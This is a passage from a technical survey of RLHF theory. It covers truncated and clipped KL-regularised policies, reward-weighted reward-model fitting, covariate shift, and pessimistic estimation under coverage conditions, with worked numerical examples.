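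The algorithm measures uncertainty with the matrix Σ, which is the sum of the outer products of the feature differences collected so far, plus a small multiple of the identity. A feature difference v passes the uncertainty test only if √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) ≤ ν. For a unit difference observed n times, the left side is about 1/√n, so a threshold of 0.01 requires about 10,000 observations in that direction. Foster and colleagues set ν to the temperature β divided by a bound on the estimation error, so the estimated reward difference for any v that passes has an error of at most β. A lower temperature therefore makes the test stricter.

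No response loses its support, so this is a different mathematical object from the truncation in the value-gap split, and the identity for the truncation error does not apply. The two also differ in what they cost. The regularised gap of the truncated softmax policy is at most

(1/β)·E[(error in the trusted differences)²] + R_max·(P_optimal + P_truncated),

where R_max is the largest possible difference in reward, and the two probabilities are those of drawing an untrusted pair under the optimal policy and under the truncated softmax policy. The second term charges the full reward range for each untrusted draw, so lowering the temperature does not shrink it in the way that it shrinks the bound for a cut.

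Truncation protects the policy from extreme scores. An ordinary tilt can make a rare, overrated response the policy's usual answer, but with truncation, a response that fails the test only ties with y′. Let C_cov be the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises any response's probability above the reference's. If the optimal policy draws an untrusted response at most half the time for a given y′, the truncated policy raises no response's probability above the reference's by more than a factor of 2e²·C_cov, or about 15·C_cov. This bound makes it practical to sample from the truncated policy by drawing from the reference and accepting or rejecting each draw.

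The algorithm also holds back good responses in untrusted directions, so it uses extra computation to make such cases rare. Before tilting, it draws many pairs from the reference and requests rewards only for those that fail the test. As the number of draws per prompt increases, the probability of an untrusted response under the optimal policy falls roughly in proportion to C_cov divided by that number, while the number of requested rewards stays bounded. With C_cov = 1,000 and 100,000 draws per prompt, this term is about 1%, up to a constant.

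### Sampling the reference with top-p

Top-p sampling does remove responses from the support. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* examines its effect on one quantity, the estimate of the normalising constant Z. The method trains the policy so that its log-probability for each response matches

log π_ref(x) + r(x)/β − log Ẑ,

where Ẑ is the average of exp(r/β) over K sampled responses. If the samples come from the top-p distribution, Ẑ approaches a different constant, Z_top-p, and the two sources of error mentioned earlier separate exactly:

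log Ẑ − log Z = (log Ẑ − log Z_top-p) + (log Z_top-p − log Z).

The first bracket is the sampling part, whose typical size falls like 1/√K. It is slightly negative on average, because the logarithm of a sample average tends to underestimate the logarithm of the true mean. The second bracket is the decoding part, which can have either sign, depending on whether top-p favours high-reward or low-reward responses.

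If exp(r/β) lies between a and b, the decoding part is at most

log(1 + ((b − a)/a)·D),

where D is the total variation distance between the top-p and reference distributions over whole responses, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses. D is not 1 − p, because the cuts accumulate from token to token. If p = 0.95 and each step removes the full 5%, the responses that survive 100 steps have a total reference probability of only 0.6%, and D is 0.994.

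Even a small D can matter. With rewards between 0 and 1, β = 0.5 and D = 0.1, the bound on the decoding part is 0.49. This part can increase the bound on the regularised gap by up to 2β√C times that amount, where C measures how much more often a response appears in the policy's output than in the training data. With C = 4, the increase can reach 0.99, nearly the whole reward range. The experiments avoid this problem by sampling the reference with p = 1.

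The intended policy here is still the untruncated tilt, so the decoding part is an error in estimating a constant and only superficially resembles the truncation error. Tilting the top-p distribution itself would come closer to a truncated policy, but the two generally wouldn't match exactly, because top-p rescales the probabilities after every token and can boost some surviving responses more than others. The truncation identity would apply exactly only if every surviving response received the same total boost.

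### Clipping the KL penalty

For a response x drawn from the policy, the KL penalty uses the log-ratio ℓ(x) = log(π(x)/π_ref(x)). Developers often clip this ratio to the range from −τ to τ so that a few extreme responses do not dominate the estimate. Tang and colleagues analyse this clipping, which changes neither the support nor the reward. They split the error into three parts and bound each one separately.

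The sampling error, for n prompts with K responses each and rewards between 0 and 1, is with probability 1 − δ at most

(1 + 2βτ)·A, where A = √(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK)).

Clipping makes this bound possible by limiting how much any one response can contribute.

The reward-shift error is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, multiplied by √(1 + χ²). The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the policy's responses have moved from that distribution. In the three-response example with the overrated C, the root-mean-square error under the reference is 0.447, and at β = 0.25 the multiplier is 4.08. This gives a bound of 1.826, compared with the policy's average reward error of 1.824. The bound is tight here because the policy concentrates on C, the one response that the reward model gets wrong.

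The clipping error is at most β times the average amount by which |ℓ| exceeds τ. More prompts and responses do not reduce it, because it comes from using a different objective. For example, take the true rewards 0, 1 and 2 with β = 1 and τ = 1. A policy that always gives response C has a log-ratio of 3.0, which the clip reduces to 1, so it scores 2 − 1 = 1.0 on the clipped objective, above the correct tilted policy's 0.65. On the true objective, always giving C scores −1.0 and the tilted policy scores 0.56. Once a log-ratio passes τ, raising the response's probability further no longer increases its penalty rate, so exactly maximising the clipped objective does not produce an exponential tilt.

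Raising τ slightly increases the sampling bound at rate 2βA and reduces the clipping bound at rate β times the fraction of responses being clipped, so the total is smallest when that fraction equals 2A. With 1,000 prompts, four responses each and 95% confidence, this means clipping the 14% of responses with the largest log-ratios. With 100,000 prompts, it means clipping 1.4%. With fewer than 20 prompts, 2A exceeds one and the total is smallest at τ = 0, which removes the KL penalty altogether.

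That last recommendation would be strange advice for training. It arises because the bound measures how accurately a developer can estimate a given policy's objective, whereas the truncation error is the reward lost by replacing one policy with another. Tang and colleagues extend the bound to policies chosen after seeing the data. For a choice among M fixed checkpoints, this adds log M inside the square roots of the sampling error. However, they treat τ as fixed in advance and describe choosing it from the same data as a heuristic.

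## The case for fitting the reward where the tilted policy will sample

Higuchi and colleagues argue that a developer should reduce the fitting error by making the reward model accurate where the tilted policy puts its probability. A standard fit gives equal weight to every sample from the reference policy. They would instead weight each sample by the exponential of its reward, which leads to the objective

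E_ref[exp(r*(x)/β₂)·(y − r̂(x))²],

where y is a noisy score for response x. Up to a constant factor, this is the average squared error under the true reward's tilt at β₂. The weights contain the unknown r*, so nobody can compute them. Higuchi and colleagues therefore study two substitutes for r* in the exponent, the observed score y and the output of a provisional reward model.

### From prediction error to lost reward

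The argument needs a link between the error of the reward model and the true reward that its policy loses. To get one, move gradually from the true reward to the learned one. For t between 0 and 1, let

r_t = r* + t·(r̂ − r*),

and let π_t be the tilt of the reference by r_t at β₂, restricted to the bounded region. The path starts at the truncated tilt of the true reward and ends at the deployed policy, so the fitting error is the total drop in expected true reward along it. Differentiating that expectation gives a covariance, just as differentiating with respect to the inverse temperature gave a variance:

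d/dt E_t[r*] = (1/β₂)·Cov_t(r*, r̂ − r*).

Integrating from 0 to 1 gives

fitting error = −(1/β₂)·∫ Cov_t(r*, r̂ − r*) dt.

This is exact. An error in the reward model reduces the policy's true reward only to the extent that it correlates with the true reward somewhere along the path. In the example with true reward −u² and learned reward −0.8u², the error is 0.2u², which is largest where the true reward is lowest. The covariance is therefore negative, and the integral gives the fitting error of 0.0182 found earlier.

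To turn the identity into a bound, let ν be the distribution under which the developer fits the reward, and let M be the largest absolute value of r* in the region. The true reward never differs from its mean by more than 2M. Rewriting the covariance as an average under ν and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives what Higuchi and colleagues call the bridge lemma:

|fitting error| ≤ (2M/β₂)·D·min_c ‖r̂ − r* − c‖_ν.

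The last factor is the root-mean-square prediction error under ν after subtracting the best constant c, since adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the policy. D is the average over t of √(1 + χ²(π_t‖ν)), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. It equals 1 if ν matches every policy on the path, and it grows when some policy on the path often produces responses that are rare under ν.

In the −u² example, fitting under the true reward's truncated tilt gives a prediction error of 0.0249. D is almost exactly 1 and 2M/β₂ is 10, so the bound is about 0.25, nearly fourteen times the actual fitting error. Most of the slack comes from the factor 2M, which allows the true reward to be 2 away from its mean, although its standard deviation under the policy is only about 0.12. Higuchi and colleagues also prove a sharper version that keeps the spread of r* along the path, and one choice of its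 exponents gives 0.021 here. They use the looser version in their main bounds.

### Which tilt to fit under

It matters whether the weights come from the true reward's tilt or the learned reward's tilt, because the two can favour very different responses. In the earlier three-response example, the reward model scores C at 2 instead of 0. At β = 0.25, tilting by the true reward produces C 0.35% of the time, while tilting by the learned reward produces it 91% of the time.

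Weighting by the true reward therefore makes the error on C look smaller. The prediction error, after the best constant shift, falls from 0.44 under the reference to 0.12 under the true reward's tilt, although the deployed policy loses 0.864 of true reward. With this weighting, a model that cannot fit every response well would fit C poorly. The bridge lemma accounts for this through D, which is about 5.5, but the resulting bound of 5.1 is far above the reward range of 1.

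Weights from the faulty reward model would instead put 91% of the weight on C, so a refit with scores for C would correct the mistake. This is a reason to weight by a provisional reward when overestimates are the main worry. However, such weights give too little weight to responses that the provisional model underrates.

### Finding the direction that matters

Weighting also affects what a neural network learns about the responses before it fits their rewards. Higuchi and colleagues study this in a single-index model, where each response is a vector x of d independent standard Gaussian numbers and its reward depends on one direction θ*:

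r*(x) = σ*(⟨θ*, x⟩), y = r*(x) + ζ.

The link function σ* is a polynomial with an upper bound, and the noise ζ is uniform between −τ and τ. The reward model has one hidden layer of N neurons, and neuron j applies a polynomial to the response's component along its own direction w_j. These directions start at random and overlap with θ* by only about 1/√d, or 0.03 when d = 1,000, so training first has to turn them towards θ*.

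How quickly the neurons turn towards θ* depends on the link function's Hermite coefficients. The kth coefficient of a function f is E[f(G)·He_k(G)], where G is a standard Gaussian and He_k is the kth Hermite polynomial. The polynomials needed here are He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1 and He₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3. The information exponent is the smallest k ≥ 1 with a nonzero coefficient. For a link function with information exponent k, a neuron with a small overlap m with θ* feels an average pull towards θ* proportional to m^(k−1), so a high exponent leaves almost no signal at the start. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) reports that ordinary training that uses each sample once needs about d^(k−1) samples, or d if that is larger.

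Transforming the labels can lower the information exponent. For example, the reward −He₄(u) = −u⁴ + 6u² − 3, which peaks at u = ±√3, has exponent 4. The second Hermite coefficient of its square is 192, so squaring the labels lowers the exponent to 2. No transformation can lower it to 1, because the reward is symmetric in u and so is any function of it. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term generative exponent for the lowest value that any transformation can reach. At d = 1,000, lowering the exponent from 4 to 2 reduces the number of samples needed from about a billion to about a thousand, ignoring constants and logarithms.

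Exponential weighting applies such a transformation automatically. While the network's output is still small, the gradient of the weighted squared error depends on the labels mainly through

y·exp(y/β₁) = y + y²/β₁ + y³/(2β₁²) + …,

where β₁ is the temperature used in this first stage of training. The y² term supplies the missing signal for −He₄, with a strength of about 192/β₁ when β₁ is large. In general, let I be the lowest power of the link function that attains the generative exponent p. The signal then has a strength proportional to β₁^(−(I−1)).

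Higuchi and colleagues give two recovery times, measured in samples and up to logarithmic factors. Weak recovery means reaching an overlap that shrinks no faster than a power of 1/log d, and strong recovery means reaching an overlap of 1 − ε:

weak recovery: β₁^(2(I−1))·d^max(p−1, 1)

strong recovery: β₁^(2(I−1))·d/ε².

A constant fraction of the neurons recover the direction if the neurons' own polynomial has a suitable nonzero Hermite coefficient. For −He₄, where I = 2, doubling β₁ quadruples both times. Once β₁ is as large as d, the weak-recovery time reaches d³, the same as without weights. Tsiolis and colleagues find a similar transition in other training methods, where the step size controls how strongly powers of the label enter the update. If the step is too small, the complexity returns to the one set by the information exponent.

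### How low the training temperature can go

These times favour a low β₁, but Higuchi and colleagues prove them only for β₁ above a constant threshold. They say the threshold keeps the network from concentrating on a few misleading high-reward samples before it has found the right direction. In the proof, the threshold guarantees that the first useful term of the expansion outweighs the later ones, which could otherwise cancel it.

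The theorem doesn't show that recovery fails below the threshold. For −He₄ without label noise, numerical integration gives a signal of 1.4 at β₁ = 72 and 3.3 at β₁ = 10, compared with 2.7 and 19.2 from the first term alone. The first-term approximation is already poor at 72, but the signal keeps growing as the temperature falls. A lower temperature also makes the gradients noisier, so the stronger signal doesn't guarantee faster recovery.

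The threshold improves on earlier work because it does not depend on d. Higuchi and colleagues compare their result with *Nonlinear transformers can perform inference-time feature learning* (Nishikawa, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose analysis required a temperature that grows with a power of log d. In high dimensions, such a temperature would make the weights nearly uniform and weaken the signal they provide.

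The same speed-up is possible without reward weighting. In *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) obtain it with the ordinary squared error by taking two gradient steps on each batch. The first step puts the label into the neuron's weights, and the second passes it through the neuron's nonlinearity, which produces powers of the label. They also note that every polynomial link has a generative exponent of at most 2. The weak-recovery time in Higuchi and colleagues' setting is therefore always roughly linear in d, and Lee and colleagues match it without reward weighting. These feature-recovery results show that exponential weighting is compatible with efficient learning, but they give little reason to prefer it.

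The Hermite argument also relies on Gaussian inputs. Tsiolis and colleagues list extensions to other spherically symmetric distributions and to inputs with a few dominant directions, but the features of real prompts and responses may not fit either. Label noise could matter too. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that heavy noise can make efficient algorithms need far more data than is theoretically necessary, even when the generative exponent is low. Higuchi and colleagues keep the noise level τ fixed, so their results do not show how recovery time depends on it.

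### Fitting the output layer

After feature recovery, Higuchi and colleagues freeze the neurons' directions, draw a random offset for each neuron, and fit only the coefficients a that combine the neurons' outputs. They use T₂ new samples and choose a to minimise

(1/T₂)·Σ_i W_i·(y_i − r_a(x_i))² + λ‖a‖²,

where r_a is the network's reward and the sum leaves out samples outside the bounded region. This is weighted ridge regression, in which λ penalises large coefficients. The weight W_i is exp(y_i/β₂) in the label-weighted fit and exp(r₀(x_i)/β₂) in the proxy-weighted fit, where r₀ is a frozen provisional reward.

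Label weights favour samples whose noise happened to be positive. With uniform noise, the fit therefore aims at r* plus the constant

τ·coth(τ/β₂) − β₂,

which is about τ − β₂ at low temperatures. The constant has no effect on the policy, but only because the noise has the same distribution for every response. Suppose τ is 0.5 for some responses and 1 for others, with β₂ = 0.1. The fit then overrates the first group by 0.4 and the second by 0.9. That difference of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the noisier responses by e⁵, or about 150. More data would not help, because the fit would be aiming at the wrong reward.

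Proxy weights avoid this problem because they do not depend on the label noise. They do depend on the quality of the proxy, and the one Higuchi and colleagues analyse is very basic. Its neurons have been through feature recovery, but its output coefficients are still the random signs from initialisation. Higuchi and colleagues suggest updating the proxy in blocks, fitting it on one batch of samples and using the result to weight the next, and say their argument applies to each block in turn.

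### The two bounds

Each bound on the fitting error separates approximation error, which remains with unlimited second-stage data, from sampling error. For label weights,

|fitting error| ≲ M·D·[β₂^(−(α+3)/2)·(1/N + ε) + β₂^(−(α+5)/4)·(T₂δ)^(−1/4)],

with probability at least 1 − 4δ. Here α = 1/(2p_max), so α = 1/2 for a reward with ordinary rounded peaks, and ≲ hides a constant factor. The approximation error comes from having finitely many neurons and imperfect directions. The sampling error shrinks only as the fourth root of the number of samples, much more slowly than the usual 1/T₂ rate for squared prediction error.

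With D and the other constants fixed and α = 1/2, keeping the sampling error at a tolerance η requires a number of samples proportional to

β₂^(−5.5)·η^(−4).

Halving the tolerance therefore takes 16 times as many samples, and halving the temperature takes 2^5.5, or about 45, times as many. The 1/β₂ in the bridge lemma is raised to the fourth power, which contributes a factor of 16 to the 45. The sharper version of the lemma could remove this factor of 16 if the spread of the true reward shrank in proportion to β₂ along the whole path.

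The remaining factor of 2.8 arises because label weighting concentrates the weight on fewer samples as the temperature falls. The effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, measures how many equally weighted samples carry the same information. For a true reward of −u² and τ = 1, 10,000 labels have an effective sample size of about 305 at β₂ = 0.1 and about 110 at β₂ = 0.05. A sample gets a large weight only if its true reward and its noise are both near their maximum.

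More second-stage samples do not reduce the approximation error. To keep that error fixed when the temperature halves, 1/N + ε must shrink by a factor of 2^1.75, or about 3.4. Shrinking ε by that factor takes about 11 times as many samples for strong recovery of the directions, because the number needed grows as 1/ε².

The proxy-weighted bound contains a further quantity, C, the largest factor by which the proxy's tilt raises the density of any response in the region above the reference:

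|fitting error| ≲ M·D·[C^(1/2)·β₂^(−1)·(1/N + ε) + C^(1/4)·β₂^(−1)·(T₂δ)^(−1/4)].

Let d_S be the dimension of the space spanned by θ* and all the neurons' directions. C grows as β₂^(−d_S) in the worst case, and as β₂^(−d_S/2) if the proxy has an ordinary rounded peak inside the region. The table shows how much the required number of samples grows when β₂ halves, with D and the tolerance fixed.

| Weights | Shape of the peak | Samples needed after halving β₂ |
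|---|---|---|
| Label | Rounded (α = 1/2) | 45 times |
| Label | Flatter (α = 1/4) | 38 times |
| Proxy, one direction | Rounded | 23 times |
| Proxy, ten directions | Rounded | 512 times |
| Proxy, ten directions | Worst case | 16,384 times |

With a single direction, proxy weights scale better than label weights because they do not concentrate on samples with lucky noise. However, the theorem guarantees recovery for only a constant fraction of the neurons, and even those are not perfectly aligned with θ*. The directions of N neurons will typically span min(N, d) dimensions. Adding neurons reduces the 1/N term but can also raise d_S. At low temperatures the second effect can outweigh the first, so a wider network can have a worse worst-case bound even though it can represent the reward more accurately.

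The hidden constants add to this difficulty because they depend on the width N, the radius R and the frozen directions, and R has to grow at least as fast as √d_S. The bounds show how the error changes with temperature and sample size for a given network, but not how it changes as the network grows.

### Choosing the deployment temperature

A lower β₂ raises the bound on the fitting error, while deploying far from the target temperature β* adds temperature error. To balance these errors, Higuchi and colleagues choose a tolerance η and call a temperature admissible if its bound on the fitting error is at most η. Among the admissible temperatures, they select the one with the smallest bound on the temperature and truncation errors combined. With everything else fixed, more second-stage samples, more neurons or better-aligned directions enlarge the admissible set.

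If M, D and the hidden constants equal one and α = 1/2, then ignoring the approximation error, the lowest admissible temperature is 0.134 when T₂δ = 1,000,000 and η = 0.5. A developer with a target of β* = 0.1 would deploy at 0.134 and accept a temperature error of about 0.017. Halving the lowest admissible temperature to 0.067 would take 45 times as many samples. Even T₂δ = 1,000,000 requires 100 million scored responses at 96% confidence.

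The rule can also select a temperature below the target, even though the target is admissible. The bound on the truncation error is proportional to β₂, and if its constant exceeds the coefficient of |β* − β₂|, which is roughly 1/2, lowering the temperature always improves the combined bound. This happens because the bounds use absolute values, and it is not evidence about which temperature is better for the actual policy.

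A developer could not apply the rule exactly in any case, because the admissible set depends on D and on constants of the true reward. D also makes the argument partly circular. D's path ends at the deployed policy, so D depends on the fitted reward, whose error the bound is supposed to control. Higuchi and colleagues assume that a known function of temperature bounds D, as studies of offline preference learning assume coverage conditions.

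That function could rise steeply. If the learned reward is within Δ of the true reward everywhere in the region, and the fit uses the true reward's tilt, then

D ≤ (exp(Δ/β₂) − 1)/(Δ/β₂).

For Δ = 0.4, the right-hand side is 3.2 at β₂ = 0.2, 13.4 at 0.1 and 372 at 0.05. The sample count grows as the fourth power of D, so if D rose from 3.2 to 13.4, the number of samples needed would be multiplied by roughly 300, on top of the factor of 45. Keeping D fixed as the temperature falls requires the largest errors to shrink too, which a small average squared error does not guarantee.

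### When weighting beats an ordinary fit

Statisticians have long studied this problem as covariate shift, where a model trained on one distribution of inputs must predict on another. The classical remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each training example's loss by the ratio of the new density to the old one. For the tilted policy, this ratio is exp(r*/β₂), up to a constant.

Whether weighting helps depends on whether the model can represent the true relationship. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that when a parametric model contains the true relationship, ordinary unweighted maximum likelihood has the best possible worst-case error, up to a constant factor. Weighting then wastes data. When the model doesn't contain the true relationship, the best fit depends on which inputs count most in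 the error, so weighting can do better.

Suppose, for example, that the reference is N(0,1), the true reward is −(u − 2)², the temperature is 1 and there is no truncation. Suppose also that the reward model can only be a straight line. Under a Gaussian, the slope of the best-fitting line equals the average slope of the true reward. That average is 4 under the reference and 4/3 under the reference tilted by the true reward.

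| Reward used in the tilt | Resulting policy | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference) | N(0, 1) | −5.00 |
| True reward | N(4/3, 1/3) | −0.78 |
| Line fitted under the reference | N(4, 1) | −5.00 |
| Line fitted under the true reward's tilt | N(4/3, 1) | −1.44 |

The policy tilted by the unweighted line overshoots the peak so far that it is no better than the reference, while the policy tilted by the weighted line achieves most of the possible gain. If the model could also fit a quadratic, both methods would find the true reward given enough data, and the unweighted fit would normally need fewer samples.

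The example also shows that updating a proxy block by block can make the policy worse with each refit. The unweighted line gives the policy N(4, 1). Refitting the line under that policy gives a slope of −4 and the policy N(−4, 1), and refitting again gives N(12, 1). The expected true reward falls from −5 to −37 to −101. Each refit is accurate where the previous policy sampled, but the new policy samples elsewhere. In this example the procedure converges only if the temperature is above 2.

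In Higuchi and colleagues' setting, the approximation term, 1/N + ε, is the error from the network's failure to represent the reward. With better features and a wider network, the problem gets closer to the case where unweighted fitting is best. The classical argument for weighting therefore depends on the approximation error, and the sampling error gives no reason to prefer weighting. Higuchi and colleagues do not bound the value gap of an unweighted fit or run experiments, so their results do not show that weighting improves on an unweighted fit.

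Research on ridge regression suggests that the unweighted fit could be a strong competitor. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, study kernel ridge regression, a close relative of the output-layer fit. If the density ratio has an upper bound, the unweighted method with a well-chosen penalty achieves the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor. Since r* has an upper bound, the ratio between its tilt and the reference also has one at any fixed temperature. When the ratio is unbounded but has a finite second moment, they use truncated weights.

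### Weighting comparisons in language models

Label weighting needs a numerical score for each response, and the comparisons that developers usually collect do not provide one. Proxy-style weighting extends to comparisons more easily. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train a policy on an initial reward model, then refit the reward model to the original comparisons with weights that reflect the new policy. The weight for a pair of responses x₁ and x₂ is

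(π(x₁)/π_ref(x₁))·(π(x₂)/π_ref(x₂)).

The method requires no new responses or labels. The covariate-shift argument justifies it because Ackermann and colleagues assume that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly. Their bound on the refitted model's excess loss is proportional to the largest weight, which can be very large because each weight is the product of two density ratios.

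The first test of the method used the full weights on a two-dimensional problem, with a reward network of only four hidden units. Standard training improved the true reward at first and then made it worse, whereas three rounds with refitting came close to the optimum. In the language-model experiments, a larger reward model served as the true reward. On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, the policy's win rate against reference summaries was 62.9% with standard training and 73.6% with three rounds.

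The language-model results are weaker evidence for weighting than they appear, because Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 to control their variance. A pair with a full weight of e¹⁰⁰ then counts only about 1.1 times as much as a pair with a weight of 1. They also reset the reference in the KL penalty to the latest policy after each round, and most of the improvement came from this change. In a comparison with one training run per method, standard training won 59.6% of the time, and changing the penalty while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. Stronger weights did not clearly help either. As the power rose from 0.001 to 0.03, the two-round win rate ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% with no consistent trend.

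## The case for coverage conditions and pessimism

Reweighting the comparisons adds no information about responses that nobody compared. Some theorists conclude that we cannot bound the fitting error without knowing how well the comparison data cover the policies we care about. They state coverage conditions under which a learned reward is safe to maximise, and use pessimism to make those conditions easier to meet.

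Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, develop both ideas for a linear reward,

r_θ(x) = θ·φ(x),

where φ(x) is a known list of d numbers describing the response x, and θ is a list of weights to learn. In a language model, φ(x) could be what remains of the network's output after removing its last layer.

### What the comparisons determine

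Let v_i be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i, and let Σ be the average of the matrices v_i·v_iᵀ over the n comparisons. Write Δ = θ̂ − θ* for the error in the fitted weights. The data-weighted norm

‖Δ‖_Σ = √(ΔᵀΣΔ)

is the root-mean-square error in the reward differences of the compared pairs.

The maximum-likelihood fit makes this error small, for three reasons:

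- The Bradley–Terry loss is curved. Its matrix of second derivatives is the average of p_i(1 − p_i)·v_i·v_iᵀ, where p_i is the predicted probability of the outcome. If no reward difference exceeds K in size, p_i(1 − p_i) is at least γ = 1/(2 + e^K + e^(−K)).
- The loss at θ̂ is no higher than at θ*. With g as the gradient at θ*, the curvature then gives (γ/2)·‖Δ‖_Σ² ≤ −g·Δ ≤ ‖g‖_Σ⁻¹·‖Δ‖_Σ.
- The gradient g is an average of noise terms with mean zero, because the true reward predicts the right probabilities. Its norm ‖g‖_Σ⁻¹ is at most about √(d/n).

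Dividing by ‖Δ‖_Σ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖Δ‖_Σ ≲ (1/γ)·√((d + log(1/δ))/n).

If the comparisons leave some direction unexplored, Σ has no inverse, so Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it.

For a feature difference v, the error in the reward difference is at most ‖v‖_Σ⁻¹·‖Δ‖_Σ. If only m of the n comparisons carry information about v, and each of those has feature difference v, then ‖v‖_Σ⁻¹ = √(n/m). The bound therefore shrinks like 1/√m, regardless of n.

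### A convergent estimate with a bad policy

Zhu and colleagues show the consequence with four responses and true weights θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Labellers compare a₁ with a₂ in all but one of the n comparisons. The remaining comparison, a₂ against a₃, is the only evidence about the first weight. The worse response, a₂, wins it 27% of the time. When it does, the fitted first weight is positive, and a greedy policy, which always gives the response with the highest fitted reward, gives a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1.0 compared with a₄.

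More comparisons of a₁ with a₂ do not improve the policy, even though the estimate converges in the norm that the theorem controls. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, and for large n it is about 0.27. Under their limits on the size of θ, the fitted first weight is about 1.36 instead of −1. This error of 2.36 adds only 2.36/√n to the data-weighted norm, or 0.024 at n = 10,000.

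### Scoring by a lower bound

The pessimistic estimator of Zhu and colleagues keeps every θ within a distance f of θ̂ in the data-weighted norm, where f is the error bound above. It scores each policy by its lowest expected reward over this set:

V̂(π) = θ̂·(E_π[φ] − b) − f·‖E_π[φ] − b‖_Σ⁻¹.

The vector b is a baseline, needed because comparisons depend only on differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting b to the most common feature vector in the data.

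With a₃ as the baseline, the estimator avoids a₁ and a₂ because their lower bounds stay below their true rewards whenever the set contains θ*. The lower bound for a₄ approaches 0.1 as n grows, so the policy eventually selects a₄. No comparison included a₄, but the data still determine its lead over a₃ because the feature difference between a₄ and a₃ equals that between a₁ and a₂.

The earlier example of responses A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and true rewards 0, 1 and 0, shows the effect on a tilted policy. Suppose labellers compare B with A 1,000 times but C with A only four times. C wins at least three of the four with probability 5/16, or about 31%. The table shows a case where C wins exactly three, with lower bounds set two standard errors below the fitted rewards.

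| Response | Wins against A | Fitted reward | Standard error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 731 of 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| C | 3 of 4 | 1.10 | 1.15 | −1.21 |

The greedy policy produces C. At β = 0.25, tilting by the fitted rewards produces C 22% of the time and has an expected true reward of 0.74, compared with 0.95 for the target policy. Tilting by the lower bounds raises this to 0.92. The remaining loss arises because the lower bounds underrate B, which makes A slightly too common.

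*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a different correction for uncertain rewards. Its pessimistic form replaces the reward with

−β·log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average is over plausible values of r. If those values follow a Gaussian distribution, the result is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. In the example this lowers C to −1.57 but B only to 0.99, and the tilted policy earns 0.95. The correction grows as the temperature falls. With a plus sign in place of both minus signs, the same formula adds the variance term and favours uncertain responses.

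### Covering one policy instead of all of them

Pessimism helps because it removes the need to know how accurate the reward is for the policy that the algorithm returns. Let π_c be any comparator, meaning a policy we would like to match, and let π̂ maximise the pessimistic score V̂. Measuring values relative to the baseline,

V(π_c) − V(π̂) = [V(π_c) − V̂(π_c)] + [V̂(π_c) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

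The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ has the highest pessimistic score. The last is at most zero because a valid lower bound never exceeds the truth. Only the uncertainty about the comparator remains:

V(π_c) − V(π̂) ≤ 2f·‖E_π_c[φ] − b‖_Σ⁻¹.

For a₄ in the four-response example, the norm on the right is √(n/(n − 1)), so the bound shrinks like 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, up to a constant, no estimator has a better worst-case guarantee for problems with a given limit on this norm. The bound does not cover a greedy policy, because nothing makes the last bracket negative. To bound a greedy policy's loss, we need accurate rewards for every policy that the algorithm might return.

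For rewards that are not linear, theorists usually measure coverage by density ratios. If the comparison data come from the reference policy, the concentrability coefficient of a policy π is

C(π) = E_π[π(x)/π_ref(x)],

which equals one plus the chi-squared divergence. All-policy concentrability means that C(π) has a limit for every policy under consideration, and single-policy concentrability means that it has one for the comparator.

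In the three-response example, the reference has a coefficient of 1, the target at β = 0.25 has 3.6, and a policy that always gives C has 20. All-policy concentrability lets a developer maximise the fitted reward directly, but the number of comparisons needed grows with the coefficient of 20. With pessimism, the number needed to match the target grows with the target's coefficient of 3.6. The difference is far larger for a language model, where a policy that always gives one particular long response can have an extremely large coefficient. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) presents relaxing the coverage requirement in this way as the main purpose of pessimism.

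Single-policy concentrability can still be demanding. If the comparator is the target policy, the left-hand side is the value gap, but a low temperature may move the target away from the data. For the reward −u² with a standard Gaussian reference, the target at β* = 0.1 has C = 3.3. If the reward is minus the sum of squares of ten independent coordinates, the coefficient is the tenth power of the one-dimensional value, about 144,000.

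Density ratios multiply in a similar way when labellers compare whole trajectories of an agent's actions. If a policy doubles the probability of its chosen action at each of 20 steps, the trajectory becomes about a million times as likely. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover the comparator's individual states and actions, rather than its whole trajectories. If the actions do not affect which states come next, the density ratio for each state and action in this example is only 2.

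### Why a KL penalty may be too weak

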